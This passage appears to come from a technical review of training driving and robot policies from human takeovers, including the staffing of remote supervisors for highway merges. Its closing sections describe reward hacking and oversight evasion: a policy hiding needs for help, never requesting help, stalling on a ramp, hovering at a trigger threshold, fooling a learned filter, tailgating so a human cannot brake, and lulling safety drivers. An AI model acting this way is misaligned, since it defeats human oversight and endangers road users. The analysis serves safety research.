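The theory compares the policy that RLIF aims for with the best possible policy, under a true reward that the algorithm never sees. It assumes that the human would not take over from their own policy. The shortfall is then at most

$$V^*-V^{\text{RLIF}}\le\min\bigl\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V* is the value of the best policy, V^exp is the value of the human's own driving, and V^ref is the value of the reference policy behind the human's judgement. Here ε is the larger of two shares, the share of steps on which the learned policy's action differs from the human's and the share on which it differs from the reference policy's. The HAIM-DRL bound defines ε differently. For DAgger, a family of methods that copy the human's corrections, the first term is V* − V^exp.

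Suppose the true reward is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so no policy can score above 100. Suppose also that the best policy scores 100, the human's own driving scores 70, and the policy the human uses to judge when to take over scores 95. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 5. RLIF can then fall short of the best policy by at most 10 points, and DAgger by at most 35. So a human who drives badly but judges well can still train a good policy.

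The bound is much weaker for real driving because it counts any difference between two actions, and two policies that choose a steering angle from a continuous range almost never choose exactly the same one. ε is therefore near 1 and the last term near 50, so the guaranteed score in this example drops from 90 to about 45. The bound also applies to a policy that has fully maximised the takeover reward, which limited training may not achieve.

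#### Experiments with simulated and real supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows two of their three tasks, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger that copies the expert's actions during takeovers.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
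|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged robot walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With the weakest expert, the walking robot still reached 103 when the timing of takeovers was informative and only 19 when they came at random, so the timing carried most of the information. But these experts intervened exactly as the theory assumes, using a value function that accurately estimated how well the robot was doing. When Luo and colleagues made that value function less accurate, the policies got worse.

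Two further tests used a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. None of the main experiments involved a car.

### From the simulator to a campus road

The 2025 method C-HAC first trains a policy on human takeovers, then lets it improve without human supervision. In the first stage, which takes about an hour, a human supervises 50,000 steps in MetaDrive, and a version of PVP learns from the takeovers. In the second stage, a copy of the policy trains for another 950,000 steps on an ordinary reward for progress, speed and avoiding collisions.

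The human-guided policy stays available as a fallback. At each step, a critic estimates the return from each policy's action, with a standard deviation σ that measures its uncertainty. The chance that the self-taught action is better is

$$P=1-\Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\text{guided}}-Q_{\text{self}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{guided}}^2+\sigma_{\text{self}}^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The self-taught policy acts only if P exceeds 85%. If its action scores 12 and the guided one 10, with a standard deviation of 2 for each, P is 76% and the guided policy acts. If both standard deviations are 1, P is 92% and the self-taught policy acts.

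The table compares the results in MetaDrive. IWR is another method that copies corrections, and SAC learns from the reward alone.

| Method | Steps of human data | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 1 million steps | None | 8,860 | 1.00 | 74% |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 56 | 2.10 | 30% |
| IWR | 37,100 | 49 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,000 | 36 | 0.90 | 81% |
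| C-HAC, first stage | 15,000 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
| C-HAC, both stages | 15,000 | 176 | 0.16 | 91% |
| Human driving | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 97% |

Human supervision made training much safer, with PVP crashing about a twelfth as often per step as SAC. Takeovers were also far more useful than recordings, since a policy that only copied 50,000 steps of recorded human driving completed none of its test drives. Takeovers show what to do in situations that the policy gets into but good human drivers rarely reach.

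C-HAC's second stage raised success from 83% to 91%, so the takeovers had not taught the policy everything it could learn. It also involved roughly 140 more crashes, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Performance fell at first when the objective changed. It dropped by 70% before recovering when Li and colleagues switched to the reward without the fallback, but by 20% with the fallback and the confidence test.

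Li and colleagues offer a proof that the combined policy cannot do much worse than the human-guided one:

$$J_{\text{combined}}\ge J_{\text{guided}}-(1-\beta)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

In this formula, β measures how often the guided policy acts. The proof is flawed because, at the paper's setting of δ = 0.15, Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −1.04, so the formula adds to the guided policy's score instead of subtracting from it. This implies an improvement that grows with the critic's uncertainty σ_max, which makes no sense. The rule ensures only that the self-taught policy acts when the critic rates its action higher, and the critic can be wrong.

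The same group ran the first stage on real roads in October 2025. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small unmanned vehicle on a route across the Tianjin University campus, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. A person could take over at any time with a button, the wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten per second, or 2 hours and 47 minutes, although the paper gives the time as about two hours.

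For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle drove almost at random and the human took over often. Takeovers then became rarer until about step 50,000, when the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles and the takeover rate jumped. The rate fell again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route without help. In tests it also got past an obstacle and a stationary vehicle, and got through a busy intersection on a second route.

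The jump at step 50,000 shows that a takeover rate depends on the road as well as the policy. A fleet could halve its rate by moving to quieter streets. The study also used only one vehicle and one training route, and it reports the takeover rate as a curve without giving a total. The C-HAC paper reports a campus run with the same routes and number of steps, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

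### How people actually intervene

The best data on human takeovers in training come from robot arms. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers also trained a separate, near-optimal policy for each task to measure how good every action was.

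People took over after the robot had been stuck or losing ground for a while. Contrary to what RLIF assumes, the quality of the robot's immediate action was almost the same whether or not someone took over. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the takeover steps in held-out data, against 45% for a rule based on bad actions. Both rules predict takeovers poorly, since only 17.5% of the steps flagged by the progress rule and 11.4% of those flagged by the action rule were takeovers.

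The corrections were also poor. After a typical corrective action, the arm needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the corrections, the human moved the arm further from its goal. Depending on the person, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

The final policy also chose different actions from the human corrections in the same situations, and its actions had higher estimated values. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and policies often settle on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. When they do, copying the human mixes two incompatible strategies.

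These figures may exaggerate how bad human corrections are. Corrections were scored against a learned policy, so a sound but different strategy could score badly. The participants moved the arm with a 3D mouse, which is much less familiar than a steering wheel. A stuck robot arm endangers nobody, whereas a safety driver often acts to prevent a crash. Drivers may well give better corrections and react more to danger than to slow progress, but this study cannot show whether they do.

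#### Using corrections loosely

The Q-OIL method gives the policy a small bonus b for actions that a human took. On its own, this would bring back the problem that Peng and colleagues found, in which a policy misbehaves to attract help. Q-OIL avoids it with two critics. One learns only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the first critic:

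$$Q_{\text{guide}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,h+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here h is 1 if a human acted and 0 otherwise. The bonus therefore never applies to the mistake that led to the takeover. It also appears less often in the training data as takeovers become rare.

Four people then trained policies with six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, HG-DAgger made some progress, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the alternative in three. Under Q-OIL, humans controlled the robot for 18% of training steps in the bottle task and 11% in the pouring task, compared with 25% and 24% under the alternative.

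Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, also treat corrections as partial guidance, in their case for robot arms. Their method, SiLRI, measures how consistently people act in each state. The policy has to stay close to the human action where people nearly always do the same thing, but can follow its own estimates of value where their actions vary. SiLRI enforces this with a separate weight for each state, which it adjusts during training.

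SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. HG-DAgger learned fastest in the first ten minutes but then lost its lead. In hanging a decorative knot on a hook, a task people find fiddly, HG-DAgger fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour. In another task, Zhao and colleagues moved a bin while the arm was closing its lid. HG-DAgger's success dropped from 93% to 7%, and SiLRI's from 100% to 93%.

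Zhao and colleagues found that the policy became too reliant on operators who corrected every small mistake. The researchers therefore wrote a procedure for when operators should step in.

### Demonstration, error or hint

A policy that treats takeovers as demonstrations to copy should learn quickly but perform worse when the human is clumsy. Both happened in the robot-arm tests. HG-DAgger started best and then declined, and in Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations it was competitive only when the simulated expert was close to perfect. The evidence from driving is similar but weaker. IA-TD3 travelled slightly less far when a third of its corrections were random, and HG-DAgger completed only 30% of its drives in MetaDrive.

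If a takeover is instead a mark of error, poor corrections should do little harm, but badly timed takeovers should do a lot. RLIF's simulated results fit this very well, and HI-TD3's results in a driving simulator support it, since random corrections made little difference there. The weakness is slow learning, because a single −1 marks an error without showing the right action. That may be why RLIF failed in the short trials with real people. The failure does not refute the idea, because RLIF's own peg and cloth experiments show that it can learn from a human operator.

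If the policy treats corrections as hints, it should learn quickly at first and then rely less on the human. SiLRI provides the clearest test. Without the copying term, it reached a similar result about 13 minutes later. With a fixed amount of copying, it started fast and then got worse as poor corrections accumulated. Results from PHIL's filter and C-HAC's second stage, both in simulated driving, are consistent with this. Treating corrections as hints is the best-supported way to use what the human *does*, although most of the support comes from robot arms and each team tested its own method.

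A supervision penalty depends on whether the timing of a takeover marks an error. A policy that only copies corrections may get better at escaping from tight gaps without learning to avoid them, so it would still need help. To prevent the situations that lead to takeovers, the developer has to penalise takeovers and apply the penalty to actions from the preceding several seconds, since people often respond to a run of behaviour rather than the last action. Learning from the penalty starts slowly, but a copying term that fades during training can compensate.

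The penalty can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Penalising takeovers will make the car more assertive if safety drivers take over because it is hesitating, as people did in the Q-OIL study, but more cautious if they take over because they are frightened. The algorithm receives the same signal in both cases, so safety drivers should record a reason for each takeover.

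## The highway-merging experiment and what it implies for staffing

The methods in the previous section train a policy to avoid takeovers of its own vehicle. Hickert, Li and Wu instead trained a policy to drive cars already on the highway, and penalised it whenever a human was supervising another car that was trying to merge. A fleet owner pays for supervision regardless of which car causes the need for it, so the owner can save money if one car makes room for another.

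### Training cars to spare another car's supervisor

The experiment is the third in the first version (2021) of Hickert and colleagues' merging paper. Traffic circulated on a 3,200-metre single-lane ring road, which imitates a highway because jams form on it much as they would on an endless road. The ring held 32 vehicles, and the learned policy drove between one and five of them. The reachability rule, with an eight-second horizon, determined when a merging car needed a supervisor.

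The learned cars received a reward for speed and a penalty at every step when the supervisor was active. The policy was a small network with two layers of 64 units. Hickert and colleagues trained it with TRPO, using seven random seeds.

The experiment compared the learned cars with connected cars, which broadcast their planned paths but do not help others merge. The learned cars cut supervision by double-digit percentages. Both groups shared their plans, so the improvement must have come from the way the learned cars drove.

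The paper describes the reward in words but doesn't give its formula or the penalty weight. It also doesn't report how the learned driving affected the rest of the traffic. A policy that cuts supervision by 20% and slows the road by 1% would be useful, while one that slows the road by 30% probably would not, and the published result is consistent with either. With a high enough penalty weight, the best policy might even be to stop short of the merge point and hold up the whole ring. The seven seeds are evidence that training works repeatedly, but they don't show whether the reduction in supervision was worth any slowdown in traffic.

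### Why the cars had to open gaps

The set-up suggests how the learned cars managed it. The 32 cars on 3,200 metres of road are 100 metres apart on average. At 50 mph, each can reach about 211 metres in eight seconds, so if the cars are evenly spaced, every car that comes down the ramp needs a supervisor.

Slowing all the traffic is a poor remedy, because the reach falls below 100 metres only when every car on the ring drives slower than 8.5 m/s (19 mph). Sharing plans also does little at this spacing. A connected car's reachable zone shrinks to its own length, but the human-driven car 100 metres behind can still reach 111 metres past the connected car, which is beyond the next car. A free stretch appears only where one connected car happens to follow another.

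Bunching works much better. Suppose one learned car drops back until the other 31 gaps have shrunk from 100 metres to 80. The gap in front of it is then 720 metres. In eight seconds, the human driver 80 metres behind it can reach 131 metres past it, which leaves 589 metres, or 18% of the ring, that no car can reach. As the traffic circulates, the merge point is therefore free 18% of the time. If five learned cars each open a gap of 300 metres and the other gaps shrink to 63 metres, the merge point is free about 24% of the time.

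These percentages were not measured in the experiment, and they ignore how often merging cars arrive during a gap. A policy that timed its gap for an approaching car could do better. But the percentages show that one to five cars can produce a double-digit cut without forcing anyone to tailgate, since 63 metres at 50 mph is a gap of nearly three seconds.

The single lane helps a great deal, because on a real highway drivers in the next lane would move into an empty 720-metre stretch, and each would add a reachable zone of 211 metres.

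### The journal version: blocking without learning

The version published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in April 2023 omits the learned policy. Hickert and colleagues instead calculate what cooperative cars could achieve if they always made room for a merging car, and they leave learning to future work. The result closest to this kind of supervision penalty therefore appears only in an earlier version that they later replaced.

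The new analysis centres on blocking, where a cooperative car on a single lane slows down or stops before the merge point and holds back every car behind it. A human-driven car therefore threatens the merge only if it is close enough to reach the merge point and no cooperative car is in between.

Let the length of the ring be 1, and let d be the share of it that a human-driven car can reach within the horizon. The car is at a distance h behind the merge point, and every value of h from 0 to 1 is equally likely. There are S cooperative cars, each at a random place on the ring. One of them lies outside the stretch between the human driver and the merge point with probability 1 − h, and all S of them do so with probability (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over all the distances from which the human driver can reach the merge point gives

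$$P=\int_0^d (1-h)^S\,dh=\frac{1-(1-d)^{S+1}}{S+1}$$

With d = 0.1 and S = 5, P is (1 − 0.9⁶)/6, or 0.078. Without blocking it would be 0.1, so five cooperative cars reduce the threat from this one driver by 22%.

The formula covers a single human-driven car, but a supervisor has to account for all of them. Hickert and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities for the individual cars, which gives an upper bound. On a ring with 16 cars, five of them cooperative, the sum over the 11 human drivers is 0.86. Without blocking, the sum is 1.1, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

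The same assumptions also allow an exact answer. The merge point is under threat when the nearest car behind it is within reach and has a human driver. With R cars on the ring, that has probability

$$\bigl(1-(1-d)^R\bigr)\,\frac{R-S}{R}$$

which is 0.56 for the 16-car ring. If the five automated cars only share their plans, the figure is 0.69. Blocking therefore reduces the chance that a merge needs supervision by about 18%, a little less than the single-car formula suggests.

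Cars in real traffic tend to collect behind a slow one rather than spread out at random. Hickert and colleagues therefore also model human drivers who bunch up behind the nearest cooperative car. With d = 0.1, the threat from each driver then falls by 48% with five cooperative cars and by 68% with 15. Their tables separate the effect of bunching from that of blocking, and bunching does not always help by itself. Once 13 of the 16 cars are cooperative, the nearest one is usually so close to the merge point that its followers are close too, and a given human driver is slightly *more* likely to be within reach than under random placement. At that point, the reduction in threat comes entirely from blocking.

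All of this depends on a cooperative car being able to block safely. A car that brakes from 50 mph at 3 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 83 metres to stop, and the cars behind it have to brake as well. Hickert and colleagues assume that the cooperative car slows gently enough for the cars behind to respond, and they leave the effect on traffic to future work.

### How many supervisors a fleet needs

Hickert and colleagues convert the chance that a merge needs help into a number of supervisors, using a formula that Agner Krarup Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. The formula applies when callers who find every line busy hang up instead of waiting, which fits merging because a car can't wait for a free supervisor.

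Suppose merges that need supervision arrive independently at an average rate λ, and each keeps a supervisor busy for an average time 1/μ. The load a = λ/μ is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. Let p_i be the share of time during which exactly i are busy. Over a long period, the number of busy supervisors must rise from i − 1 to i as often as it falls back, so

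$$\lambda\,p_{i-1}=i\mu\,p_i,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_i=\frac{a^i}{i!}\,p_0$$

The shares have to add up to 1. With k supervisors, the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy is

$$P_k=\frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}a^i/i!}$$

The formula holds even when λ equals or exceeds μ, because a system that turns requests away cannot build up a queue. Hickert and colleagues unnecessarily require λ to be smaller than μ, which would keep the load below a single busy supervisor, and their own examples far exceed that limit. The formula also depends only on the average duration of a merge, so it would still hold if, as they worry, the model makes too many merges unrealistically short.

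The paper roughly estimates that a highway trip lasts 18 minutes and that supervising its one merge takes a minute. If merges came one after another with no gaps, one supervisor could cover 18 cars, and ten could cover 180. Because merges come at random, ten supervisors facing a load of 10 would, by the formula, miss 21% of requests, even though each would be idle for about a fifth of the time.

If cooperation halves the load to 5, the same ten people miss 1.8%. Reaching that level by hiring would take 17 supervisors in total. The best argument for penalising a policy's use of supervision is that a moderate cut in demand can reduce misses as much as a much larger staff would.

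Cutting the load reduces the share of missed requests by a larger factor when there are more supervisors relative to the load. With ten supervisors, a 22% cut in load, from 10 to 7.8, roughly halves the missed share, from 21% to 11%. With 20 supervisors, the same cut reduces it by a factor of 16, from 0.19% to 0.012%. Pooling supervisors also reduces missed requests. Two separate teams of ten, each with a load of 5, miss 1.8% of requests, while a single team of 20 with the combined load misses 0.19%.

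In the journal version, one supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles could cover 99.9999% of merges if 30% of traffic is cooperative, MIT News reports. Without cooperation, the same staffing ratio would cover just over 90%, according to Hickert and colleagues.

They also found that supervision is hardest when automated and human-driven cars are about equally common, and that with cooperation this peak comes at a lower share of automated cars. They do not explain the shift, but their tables suggest a reason. Demand for supervision depends on the number of automated cars that merge multiplied by the chance that a human driver threatens each merge. As the fleet grows, more automated cars merge, but each merge is less likely to be threatened. On a ring of 16 cars, the product peaks at about 50% automated cars when those cars only share plans. Blocking makes the threat shrink faster, which moves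 the peak to just under 40%. Supervisors of a growing fleet should therefore be busiest partway through the transition.

### A day of merges in California

The ring-road figures rest on assumed arrival rates. In their 2024 study, Hickert and colleagues instead estimated the rates from traffic counts for Wednesday, 1 August 2018, on the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. They reconstructed the day's traffic second by second in a simulator and counted the supervisors needed at 1,097 merge points. The reachability rule used a five-second horizon this time. A supervisor who took on a merge stayed with it until the last moment the rule required supervision.

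The table gives the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment of the day when 75% of vehicles are automated.

| County | One per automated car | Every merge | Reachability rule, no communication | Rule with shared plans | Rule with cooperation | Speed lost through cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10,025 | 101 | 59 | 41 | 37 | 0.5% |
| San Bernardino | 10,171 | 111 | 49 | 30 | 30 | 3.1% |
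| Los Angeles | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 49 | 38 | 0.5% |

Hickert and colleagues correctly report that cooperative cars need over 99% fewer operators than one per car, in every scenario. Cooperation contributes little to this saving, because supervising every merge, including merges onto an empty road, already saves about 99% in this table. Almost all of the saving comes from the study's untested assumption that a car needs no human between merges.

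The more useful comparison is between cars that cooperate and cars that only share their plans. In Los Angeles, cooperation lowers the peak from 49 supervisors to 38. In San Bernardino, it does not lower the peak, and it slows traffic by 3.1%. Cooperation has even less effect on average daily demand, which it reduces by at most 13% across the nine combinations of county and share of automated cars, and never in San Bernardino. Hickert and colleagues suggest that cooperation may matter less on sparsely used highways.

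The small loss of speed in Los Angeles also adds up to a substantial delay across all vehicles. At this share of automated cars, roughly 10,600 vehicles are on the county's interstates at an average moment, and slowing them by 0.5% adds about 53 hours of total travel time every hour. Compared with shared plans, cooperation reduces the average number of busy supervisors by one. Even if the company could send home 11 supervisors all day, which is the whole difference at the peak, passengers and other road users would lose almost five hours for each hour of supervision saved. A reward that counts only the learned cars' own speed would leave out most of this delay.

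This study also used a different kind of cooperation from the two earlier ones. Under a hand-written rule, a car moved into the next lane when there was space, freeing a lane for a merging car. The 2021 policy controlled speed on a single lane, and the 2023 analysis assumed perfect blocking. The California results therefore don't confirm either earlier study, and they don't involve a learned policy.

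#### Where the 3.67 nines come from

The study's other main finding is that cooperation improves reliability by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, or "nines". Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of requests answered is a gain of one nine. The gain is one nine when 25% of vehicles are automated, four at 50% and six at 75%. A company starting out would be at the low end of this range.

These gains are relative to cars that do not communicate, so they include the benefit of sharing plans. For Los Angeles at 50%, the daily average load is 16.2 without communication, 11.5 with shared plans and 11.3 with cooperation. With 36 supervisors, the Erlang formula gives one missed request in about 116,000, 240 million and 370 million respectively, so sharing plans accounts for 3.3 of the 3.5 nines gained. Hickert and colleagues used the busiest hour instead of the daily average, so their split will differ,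 but these numbers support radios much more strongly than altruistic driving.

A figure like one in 370 million is also hard to take literally, because the formula leaves out network failures and staff evacuations, either of which would be a far more common reason for a missed request.

### When requests arrive together

The Erlang formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another. On the road, a traffic light can release a group of cars onto a ramp together, and a storm can cause problems for every car in a county. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw (2019) instead models requests to a remote support centre as arriving in large batches, and calculates the chance that they exceed its capacity.

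Even small batches of simultaneous requests make a large difference. Ten supervisors with a load of 5 miss 1.8% of single requests. If five cars request help at once on top of that load, there is a 38% chance that at least one gets no supervisor. Cooperation may add to this problem, because a car that holds back traffic to help one merge sends a dense group on to the next ramp, where several merging cars could need help at once.

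*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an extreme case, an emergency order that affects automated vehicles across a large area. It cites a queueing estimate that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators if every vehicle were automated. The lockdown alone could produce 147,000 requests at once, nearly eight per operator. No plausible reduction in ordinary supervision would free enough operators to handle them, so the vehicles must have a way to stop safely without a human.

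A high success rate per request can also mean frequent failures across a fleet. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) makes this point about drones that need replacing in flight. The usual target is to meet 99% of requests, but a mission with 100 independent requests would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure. In Los Angeles, with 25% of vehicles automated and no communication, the rule keeps an average of 8.1 supervisors busy. If each merge takes 30 seconds, that is about 23,000 supervised merges a day, and at 99.9% reliability about 23 of those would have no supervisor. Most would end harmlessly because the rule raises many false alarms, but Hickert and colleagues do not estimate how many.

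The number of supervisors on duty also has to vary with the time of day. In the same scenario, the Los Angeles peak was 32 supervisors, about four times the average of 8.1. If the load stayed at 8.1 all day, 32 simultaneous requests would almost never occur. A company that staffed for the average would be badly short of supervisors in the afternoon, when the county's demand spiked.

### Human limits

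Every supervisor in these models is ready within five or eight seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government evidence review, reports response times of 3 to 20 seconds in studies of drivers inside the vehicle. With a 20-second horizon, a car at 50 mph has a reachable distance of 647 metres instead of 211. In the earlier example of one learned car with a 720-metre gap, the free share of the ring then falls from 18% to about 5%. The value of cooperation therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can take control. When they take longer, the cars need more supervision and larger gaps.

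The 2024 study leaves breaks, and the time a supervisor needs between tasks, to future work. It notes that the average is well below the peak, so staff would seldom work at full capacity. That is true over a whole day, but it does not lighten the work during a busy afternoon.

#### The five-vehicle finding from Coventry

The number of vehicles one person can watch is a separate limit. For *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University asked 24 people to monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles on suburban streets. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person could supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because the studies mixed watching with controlling. The Coventry participants only watched, and passed any vehicle that seemed to need help to a separate operator.

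*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the task in more detail. Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles on a 50-inch screen. Vehicles occasionally stopped for about 20 seconds on average. Roughly once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop, designed to tempt the participant to step in.

Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. According to the paper's abstract, they could cope with brief surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. But Rogerson (2025), in *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. The abstract is more reliable because the researchers wrote it, but 15 minutes is too short to test what anyone can sustain for a whole shift. Rogerson also gives an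 average response time of 13 seconds, longer than either horizon in the merging studies.

The limit of five vehicles and the ratio of 47 to one are compatible because they describe different jobs. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, the Coventry participants were fleet managers. The supervisors in the merging studies are on-call remote operators who each handle one vehicle at a time, while a formula monitors the vehicles.

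The size of the savings therefore depends on trusting the formula to identify dangerous merges. At the Los Angeles peak with 25% of vehicles automated, 5,067 automated cars are on the road and cooperative driving leaves 25 merges to supervise. If people had to spot the dangerous merges themselves, with each person watching five cars, the county would need more than 1,000 monitors instead of 25 supervisors. That would still be about 80% fewer than one per car.

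Waymo can have about 43 vehicles per agent on duty for the same reason, since its agents only answer requests. That ratio is weak evidence about merging, because a Waymo vehicle can often wait for advice, but a car at the end of a ramp needs somebody to act within seconds. MIT News describes remote supervision at highway speed as hypothetical. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review by Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues, is sceptical of business plans with more than 30 vehicles per operator. It argues that remote work differs fundamentally from driving in the vehicle, because communication is delayed, attention is divided and operators are less able to step in on time.

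Some remote tasks allow one person to serve several cars. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways to guide vehicles past roadworks. Operators could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. However, they were alert and rested, and a vehicle at roadworks can wait while its operator looks elsewhere. One supervisor per car is the safer assumption for a merge.

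#### Too little to do

The Coventry study also found that people who monitored only three vehicles tended to micromanage them and called for help that the vehicles did not need. A policy that learns from human interventions would therefore receive more penalties for the same driving in a lightly loaded control room than in a busy one. A company that raised the number of vehicles per monitor from three to five might see its intervention rate fall with no change in the policy.

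The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help, with a correlation of 0.83. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a preference for acting over waiting. Messages from the vehicle had an even stronger influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. A policy that controlled its own messages could therefore avoid most interventions by never requesting help.

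Passengers were getting in or out during 53.7% of the unnecessary interventions. Those stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see what was happening inside the vehicle. If a developer penalised the policy for these interventions, it could learn to cut passenger stops short.

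## Checking whether less supervision means safer driving

The supervision penalty is zero for any merge that gets no human help, whether or not it needed help. Training can raise the score by producing more merges that need no help or more that need help but don't get it. When requests for help fall, the developer has to find out separately how many merges still needed it.

### An audit of 1,000 merges

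Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 merges from before training with the penalty and 1,000 from afterwards, in similar traffic. For each merge, they decide whether a human should have been supervising. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that there are no false alarms.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that needed help | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Needed help and got it (requests) | 48 | 20 | −58% |
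| Needed help and got none | 2 | 10 | Five times as many |
| Share of needs missed | 4% | 33% | |

Requests for human help fell by 28. Safer driving accounts for 20 of these, because 20 fewer merges needed help. The other eight reflect an increase in merges where the policy needed help but didn't request it. The policy's reward rises by the same amount for each of the 28.

Whether the road is now safer depends on how much human help reduces the risk of a crash. Suppose a dangerous merge ends in a crash with probability q₁ when a human helps and q₀ when nobody does. Expected crashes per 1,000 merges then go from 48q₁ + 2q₀ to 20q₁ + 10q₀. They rise whenever q₀ is more than 3.5 times q₁. With q₁ at 1% and q₀ at 10%, they rise from 0.68 to 1.2, even though fewer merges are dangerous. If help only halves the risk, the trained policy is safer.

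The company will probably notice the improvement first, because its logs show requests but not missed needs. Missed needs are also rare, so a difference in their counts could be due to chance. Chance alone would split 12 of them at least as unevenly as 2 and 10 about 4% of the time.

### Ways to need less help on paper

Simulated cars have learned to stand still instead of merging, though under a different reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used PPO to train cars that join a highway from a ramp. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently.

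Suppose 20 cars on the main road travel at 20 m/s. If a ramp car merges and everyone then drives at 19 m/s, the average speed is 19 m/s. If the ramp car stops and never gets its passengers to their destination, the other cars stay at 20 m/s and the average is slightly higher, at 400/21, or about 19.05 m/s.

A supervision penalty strengthens this incentive, because a car that parks far enough from the merge point never triggers the reachability rule. However, it is only a prediction that a car trained with that reward would stand still. Having a human decide when to intervene offers some protection, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when a robot stalls.

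Pan and colleagues tried four faulty traffic rewards, and with three of them the behaviour of larger networks also shifted abruptly away from the real goal. Good driving by a small network, such as the merging policy of Hickert and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will drive well.

A second observed failure, again under a reward for speed, is holding up other traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses the same merging task and describes the stopped car blocking the cars behind it on the ramp. A supervision penalty could also hold up traffic on the main road, but Hickert and colleagues did not report how much their learned policies delayed other cars.

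A policy can also stay just outside the trigger's threshold. Under the eight-second rule, a main-road car at 50 mph incurs the full penalty when it is 211 metres from the merge point and none at 212 metres, so the reward gives it a reason to drop back one metre but not to drop back further. Hickert and colleagues do not report how close their learned cars stayed to the threshold, so this behaviour is also a prediction.

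Worse, there is direct evidence that a policy can learn to fool a learned trigger. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which a policy learned to produce adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network, and these defeated the learned filter that was supposed to block its bad actions.

Passing the burden to another vehicle follows from the reward, but the best-known example is a thought experiment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn points for a quick journey and lose a few for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not dare to brake when the other car is close behind, so the rear car learns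 to tailgate. This stops the takeovers and leaves Adam unable to brake even when there is snow on the road.

A merging car could do something similar by pushing into a gap and making the human driver behind it brake. That driver prevents the collision, but a trigger that counts only interventions by the company's supervisors would not record the braking. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), a car loses 5 points for making another car brake hard, compared with 5 or 10 for a collision.

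The last possibility is that the policy drives so smoothly that the safety driver stops checking. If 50 merges in 1,000 are dangerous and the driver notices 40% of the dangerous ones, the driver takes over 20 times. The penalty is the same as if only 20 merges were dangerous and the driver noticed them all, so training can lower the penalty by making the driver less watchful.

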